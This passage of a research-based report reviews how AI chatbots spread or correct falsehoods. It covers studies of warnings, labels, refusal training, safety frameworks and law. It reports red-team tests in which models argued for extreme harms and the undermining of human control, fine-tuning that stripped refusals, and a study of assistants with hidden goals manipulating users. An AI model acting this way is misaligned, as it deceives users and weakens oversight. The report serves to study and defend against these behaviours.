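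The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video was common, so video may protect the truth less well now. SSRC's *New Synthesis Report* summarises a meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment of 24 publications with 33,801 participants. In more recent studies, people found AI-generated text more credible and were more sceptical of visual misinformation, including deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio). That scepticism helps when a video is fake, but it would help a lying politician if people were equally sceptical of real recordings. The summary does not establish that they are.

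### Warnings that spread distrust

Warning people about AI falsehoods could reduce their trust in true information. Because most news is true, even a small loss of trust can outweigh the benefit of believing fewer false claims. Suppose a reader sees 95 true claims and 5 false ones, and believes 90 of the true ones and 2 of the false ones. She misjudges 7 claims. If a warning leads her to believe only 1 false claim but also only 86 true ones, she misjudges 10.

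The evidence is mixed on whether teaching people about generative AI or misinformation also makes them doubt accurate information. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) found that information about generative AI made news less believable. In the playbook experiment, by contrast, a full briefing on misinformation lowered the average rating of false claims from 3.03 to 2.80 and left that of true claims at 5.08. Discernment, the gap between the two averages, therefore rose from 2.05 to 2.28. The chance that a person rates a random true claim above a random false one also rose, from 76% to 80%, but this improvement was no longer clear when the researchers put back three participants they had excluded.

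The content of the warning may explain the difference. Telling people that machines can now fake anything gives them a reason to doubt everything, whereas teaching them how misinformation works gives them something to look for in a particular claim. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differed in other ways.

Labels have a similar drawback. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment with a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw a text labeled as AI-generated. The label lowered the text's perceived accuracy but had little wider effect. Such a label would make a true article less credible too. AI fact-checkers can also do harm when they make mistakes. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which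 people became less likely to believe true headlines that an early version of ChatGPT had called false.

Trust in news has fallen to 37%, the lowest since 2015, across the countries the Reuters Institute surveys, according to Advanced Television's summary. Chatbots may have contributed, but politics, the economy and the news organisations themselves could also explain the fall.

### Answers that nobody else sees

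False statements in a private chat rarely attract corrections because the chat leaves no public copy. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, argues that this matters most for everyday questions, such as whether magnesium helps with sleep. Many people already rebut falsehoods about vaccines in public, but few would learn what a chatbot had told one person about a supplement. McNeil has an interest in the problem because he founded Metafact, a service that assesses health evidence, but the point doesn't depend on his own data.

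A person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may not look for a correction either. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer, and chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors made them more careful, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. The experiments don't measure how often chatbots give wrong answers.

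Privacy also limits the damage, because a falsehood told in one conversation spreads from there only if the user repeats it. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, chatbots that debunked conspiracy theories changed what people would post much more than chatbots that promoted them did. However, a popular chatbot can give the same false answer to a million people, even if none of them pass it on.

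### Could chatbots make people better informed?

A chatbot that is wrong a fifth of the time could still improve people's beliefs if they would otherwise have relied on something worse, or on nothing. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues tested this in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), a series of randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Some participants researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the internet. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell about as much in the chatbot group as in the search group. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers ran the trials, notes that the trials covered one country, one election, a few models and short sessions.

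The result compares chatbots with searching, so it suggests that people who switch from search engines to chatbots lose little. NPR's later test supports this, since chatbots failed less often than search engines on foreign propaganda. People who would not have searched at all might gain more from chatbots, while those who give up a good newspaper for them might lose.

Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg are now collecting such evidence in the *AI Trials Observatory*, a "living" review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. They published the first version in November 2026 and plan to update it as new trials appear. Velez and colleagues cite its estimate that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person after such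 a conversation is less convinced than about two-thirds of those who didn't have one.

AI seems to persuade people mainly through evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of a chatbot that argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. The version that had to persuade without facts or reasoned counterarguments was less effective than all the others. Telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and belief among those people still fell by 9.1 points out of 100.

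These trials show what chatbots can do when researchers instruct them to correct a false belief, but they fall far short of showing that chatbots improve public knowledge. Costello and colleagues found that similar conversations could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they could lower it. As with political persuasion, the effect on a population also depends on how many people have these conversations. A chatbot that relies on evidence is limited by the evidence it can find, so the benefit should be smallest on the neglected subjects where errors and planted claims survive most easily.

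### What nobody can measure yet

One in five Britons now use AI to access news, according to a survey by the regulator Ofcom (Ponsford, 2026). That is enough people to make the total effect of this use an important question. But researchers outside the AI companies have no representative sample of what chatbots tell these people. They can ask a chatbot their own questions, but those may differ from the public's, and they may be testing a different version of the chatbot. When the charity Full Fact found errors in an earlier test, OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and Google objected that the charity had used out-of-date models.

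AI companies have records of users' conversations and have published figures on what those conversations are about, but not on how many false claims users read or believed. Even with every transcript, researchers could not tell hallucinations from strategic lies without also seeing the system prompt, the retrieved pages and often details of how the model was trained.

The share of AI-written text is uncertain because detectors make mistakes and can't clearly classify a model's draft that a person has edited or a person's draft that a model has polished.

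The hardest thing to measure is what the public would believe if chatbots did not exist. A randomised trial can keep a few hundred people away from a chatbot, but they still read articles journalists wrote with AI and talk to friends who use it. Comparing countries with more and less AI use would not isolate its effect, because those countries also differ in other ways. Public knowledge or trust could therefore slowly decline or improve for years before anyone could say how much of the change was due to AI.

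## What reduces the spread of falsehoods by persuasive AI?

In experiments, warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them, or having a second AI alert them during the conversation, cuts the chatbot's influence by roughly half. Merely labeling a message as coming from an AI does very little. Developers can train models to refuse, and some laws forbid deceptive uses of AI. However, most remedies that researchers have tested on users make people harder to persuade in general, which protects them from strategic lies but could also make them slower to accept a correction.

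### Training models to refuse

Post-training can teach a model to refuse requests for harmful persuasion, as GPT-5.2 mostly did when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested how willing models are to attempt persuasion. They instructed each model to persuade a user of one of 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to calls for torture and mass murder. GPT-4o played a user who disagreed, and judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. Its judgments matched human labellers' 84% of the time. Because no real person was the target of persuasion, the researchers could include topics too dangerous for an ordinary persuasion experiment.

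The test exposed a gap in refusal training. GPT-4o refused to help users directly with any of 100 extremely harmful acts, but when told to talk someone else into them, it tried for 59 of them.

FAR.AI, the research organisation that ran the test, gave the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its report *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* says that newer versions of their models then attempted harmful persuasion much less. But the improvement did not last at every company. In a second round of tests, published in February 2026 as *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the most harmful acts. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and 25% on its high one. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 35% of the time. Companies have since replaced all these models, but the reversal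 shows that a safeguard in one release can be missing from the next.

Refusals also prevent only some harmful persuasion. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time when asked to promote conspiracy theories or argue for undermining human control of AI. Users can also remove refusals by retraining a model. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own customisation service, and its refusal rates on the most harmful topics fell from 9–39% to 2% or less. Models that anyone can download may not need retraining. In a small student project in 2026, Begmuratov found that four of them argued for conspiracy theories in 85% to 100% of cases.

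### Training models to be truthful

Developers can also reward truthfulness directly. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* reports that training a model to leave its listener with fewer false beliefs cut deception by about 78% compared with ordinary chatbots. Rewarding the accuracy of the listener's beliefs is better than rewarding only the accuracy of each sentence, because a chatbot can mislead using true statements alone, which is called paltering.

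The weakness of this training is that someone has to know the truth. In a simulated sale, the researchers write the facts themselves and can check the listener's final beliefs against them. On a disputed political question, the trainer would have to rely on human raters or an AI fact-checker, and the model would learn their errors too.

### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind (2025) added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September of that year. Under the current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause additional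 harm on a severe scale. The company would then need to show that safeguards such as further training and account monitoring had made the risk of a public release acceptable.

To measure how well AI can manipulate people, the company ran nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the AI's success at manipulating people on one subject did not predict its success on another, and that it was least effective on health. A model that fails to manipulate people about investments could therefore still manipulate voters in an election.

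Such tests also need enough participants to detect a change. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than earlier models but saw no evidence that it was more effective. FAR.AI's researchers point out that on one measure, the odds of changing someone's mind had more than doubled. The study had too few participants to tell whether this was chance, so Google's failure to find an effect is only weak evidence that there was none.

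The framework leaves the company considerable discretion. It calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory", and it counts a release as less risky if rivals already offer similarly capable models with weaker safeguards. This makes sense for a single release, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

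OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of four risk categories in the first version, from 2023, but the company said it would instead address the problem through its rules on model behaviour and use, which restrict political campaigning. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to include it in its framework's commitments. Usage rules can deal with a customer who runs an influence operation, but they set no level of persuasiveness at which a company must hold back a model. Google's threshold applies to severe harm, so it would not cover most everyday strategic lies, such as a shopping assistant's false claim about a product.

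### A second AI that warns the user

Another approach is to have a second AI follow the conversation and advise the user privately. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested such a "warden" with 120 people. Each participant discussed four decisions with an AI assistant: which job candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, which business strategy to present, and how much access to their computer to give a coding program. In two of the four conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker fee. The warden could not see the assistant's private reasoning or block its messages.

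People made the choice the manipulative assistant steered them toward 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for computer access, 38 for the business strategy and 19 for hiring, though the hiring reduction may be due to chance. The 65.4% includes people who would have made the same choice without being steered, so it overstates how many the assistant misled.

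The warden also raised false alarms. When the assistant was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. In the hiring task, for example, the warden often flagged normal discussion of the candidates' strengths as manipulation.

Whether a warden is worth having therefore depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose a share q of assistants are manipulative and every wrong choice does the same harm. The warden prevents more wrong choices than it causes if

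35.0q > 8.6(1 − q),

which means that q must be above 8.6/43.6, or about 20%. Most everyday conversations with chatbots probably fall well below that, so a warden makes more sense with a seller's assistant than with a general one. The calculation probably overstates the cost, though. In the computer task, users whom the warden had made cautious usually found a safer way to get the job done, such as sending a single file.

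A warden can reduce manipulation even if it is less capable than the AI it watches. In simulations with AI models playing the users, manipulation succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. A small warden could run on the user's device, which would keep the conversation private.

A warden with access only to the conversation would probably have trouble detecting palters, because the assistant has left out the fact that matters. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden could also be biased against some values or groups.

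### Outside audits of political answers

Outsiders can look for slant by asking a chatbot matching questions from opposite political sides. In a 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. The raters saw most of the models as leaning left, and saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral. Repeating the same questions over time can also show when an owner changes a chatbot's politics, as The New York Times's tests of Grok did.

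However, people may see an answer as balanced if it gives equal space to a true claim and a false one. Auditors could also easily miss an instruction that rarely takes effect, like the one in Velez and colleagues' stealth experiment.

### Warnings and short lessons

The simplest protection for users is a short warning. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had some participants read a few sentences before talking to a chatbot, explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate by presenting information selectively. In total, 1,992 Americans argued with GPT-4.1 about housing policy, and another 1,216 argued with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions.

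Across both experiments, the warning reduced persuasion by 48.1% (plausible range 36.8% to 59.5%). But the chatbots moved unwarned people by an average of 8.4 points out of 100, and the warnings reduced that shift by about 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The two calculations weight the issues differently, and the 8.4-point average is very uncertain. The warning clearly helped, but the 48.1% estimate is less certain than its narrow range suggests.

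Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no clear difference. That is encouraging, because a school or government can give a general warning without knowing what any particular chatbot will argue.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a more elaborate lesson on 274 Americans. Participants played a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated example answers and picked the replies that a reward system would score highest. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. Both groups then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them for no stated cause, or recommended hotels.

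The lesson lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the control group were persuaded, about 37% of those who had the lesson would be. The 42% estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 4% to 65%.

People who had the lesson were also somewhat less likely to give to the charity, which the researchers considered an ethical request. Those who did pay gave more to the charity than payers in the control group, and less to the chatbot with no cause. That could be a sign of better judgment, but the comparison is between small groups of people who had already agreed to pay.

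Both studies therefore show more clearly that people can be helped to resist persuasion than that they can be helped to tell accurate information from false. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but they did not test whether their warning also made people resist accurate information. Both studies measured effects soon after the lesson or warning, so they cannot show whether the protection lasts or whether people stop noticing a warning they see every day.

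### Labels that say "AI"

Labels that disclose AI authorship, which are popular with lawmakers, had no clear effect on persuasion in a July 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans, reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a plausible range of about 2 points either way. The label also did not clearly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

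Some earlier experiments seem to conflict with this result. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-generated, and another in which people preferred a chatbot's legal advice to a lawyer's only when they didn't know the source. Part of the explanation may be that people can rate a message lower because of its author yet change their minds just as much. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people had firm views, so their result may not hold for more divisive ones.

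Labels don't seem to work in conversation either. In July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested a label modelled on the EU's with 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign.

| What people saw | Change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
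| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

Nearly everyone remembered the label, but it gave them little new information, because at least 98% of people in every group realised they were talking to an AI. Learning the chatbot's aim and instructions made people argue back more and see the conversation as more manipulative. But this kind of disclosure depends on whoever runs the chatbot writing it honestly. A strategic liar would have good reason to describe the aim as "information", so the researchers recommend making disclosures binding and open to audit.

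### Debunking beliefs that people already hold

AI can also correct falsehoods that people already believe. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of 128 claims the AI made and rated 99.2% of them true and none false.

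The method works by answering a person's own reasons for believing the theory, which a general article might never mention. Later trials, including the nine that the AI Trials Observatory combined, have mostly confirmed the effect. A 2025 experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the method also worked when people thought they were talking to a human, so it does not depend on special trust in machines.

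In *Just the Facts*, a warning about AI persuasion had no detectable effect on how well these debunking conversations worked. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political attitudes, where both sides often have reasonable arguments. If so, a warning might do little harm to debunking but also give little protection from a chatbot that promotes a conspiracy theory.

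The main limit on debunking is how many people it reaches. Participants were paid to describe their beliefs and hear the other side, but people who are sure of a conspiracy theory have little reason to seek out such a conversation.

### What the law requires

Several laws now apply to persuasive AI, though none was written mainly for political conversations with chatbots.

| Rule | Applies since | What it does |
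|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Bans hiding that a bot is a bot in order to deceive people about a purchase or a vote |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Bans certain harmful manipulative or deceptive techniques |
| EU political advertising regulation | 10 October 2025 | Requires political advertisements to name their sponsor and explain any targeting based on personal data |
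| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act comes closest to banning strategic lies. It prohibits techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that deceived a man into replacing his blood pressure tablets with a useless capsule might well violate it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

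The ban is harder to apply to political persuasion. An experiment can show that a chatbot moved opinions by 3 points on average without identifying anyone whose decision it changed, and a vote for another candidate is not obviously a harm.

Article 50 and the California law both address whether people know they are talking to a chatbot. They could help against covert accounts like those in the Reddit experiment, but a chatbot that is openly artificial can comply and remain just as persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* suggests borrowing from the EU's advertising regulation, which requires advertisers to reveal who is behind a message but does not govern chatbots.

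By 2025 more than half of US states had rules on AI in election material. Most target deepfakes of candidates, so they would not cover a chatbot's typed arguments. US law also protects many false political statements. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive election content, one because it conflicted with a federal law that shields online platforms and the other because it violated free speech. Sellers have less protection because consumer law forbids deceptive advertising, including some statements that mislead by omission. The herbal capsule's seller could therefore face legal trouble for a kind of claim that would be lawful in politics.

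### Who decides what is true?

The main objection to enforcing truthfulness is that it gives the enforcer power over what counts as true. A mistaken or dishonest regulator could push every chatbot in the same direction, and so mislead more people than a liar with a single chatbot could. China's government already exercises this power over chatbots. In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and the order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as a distorting ideology. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al.), which proposed truthfulness standards, also warned that political interests could capture the bodies that apply them.

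One argument for a public standard of truth is that chatbot owners already decide what their chatbots present as true when they choose the training data, rewards and system prompt, usually in private. A public standard would at least be open to criticism. This is a good argument for making owners disclose those choices, but a weaker one for a single authority. People who distrust Grok can compare its answers with Claude's, and they would lose that check if both had to follow the same official version.

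Evans and colleagues proposed a narrow standard, a rule against negligent falsehoods. It would apply to an invented clinical trial but not to a claim that a tax cut is wise. This would reduce the number of disputes, but someone would still have to judge claims on which experts disagree or later turn out to be wrong. The rule would also allow most palters, which are true statements meant to mislead.

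Other rules avoid much of the problem because nobody has to decide what is true. A regulator could require companies to disclose who is paying for an answer and what the chatbot's instructions are. It could also test whether a chatbot stops praising a product once the seller's instructions are removed. Such rules would not prevent honest mistakes, or falsehoods that a chatbot picked up from the web and would repeat without anyone paying for them.
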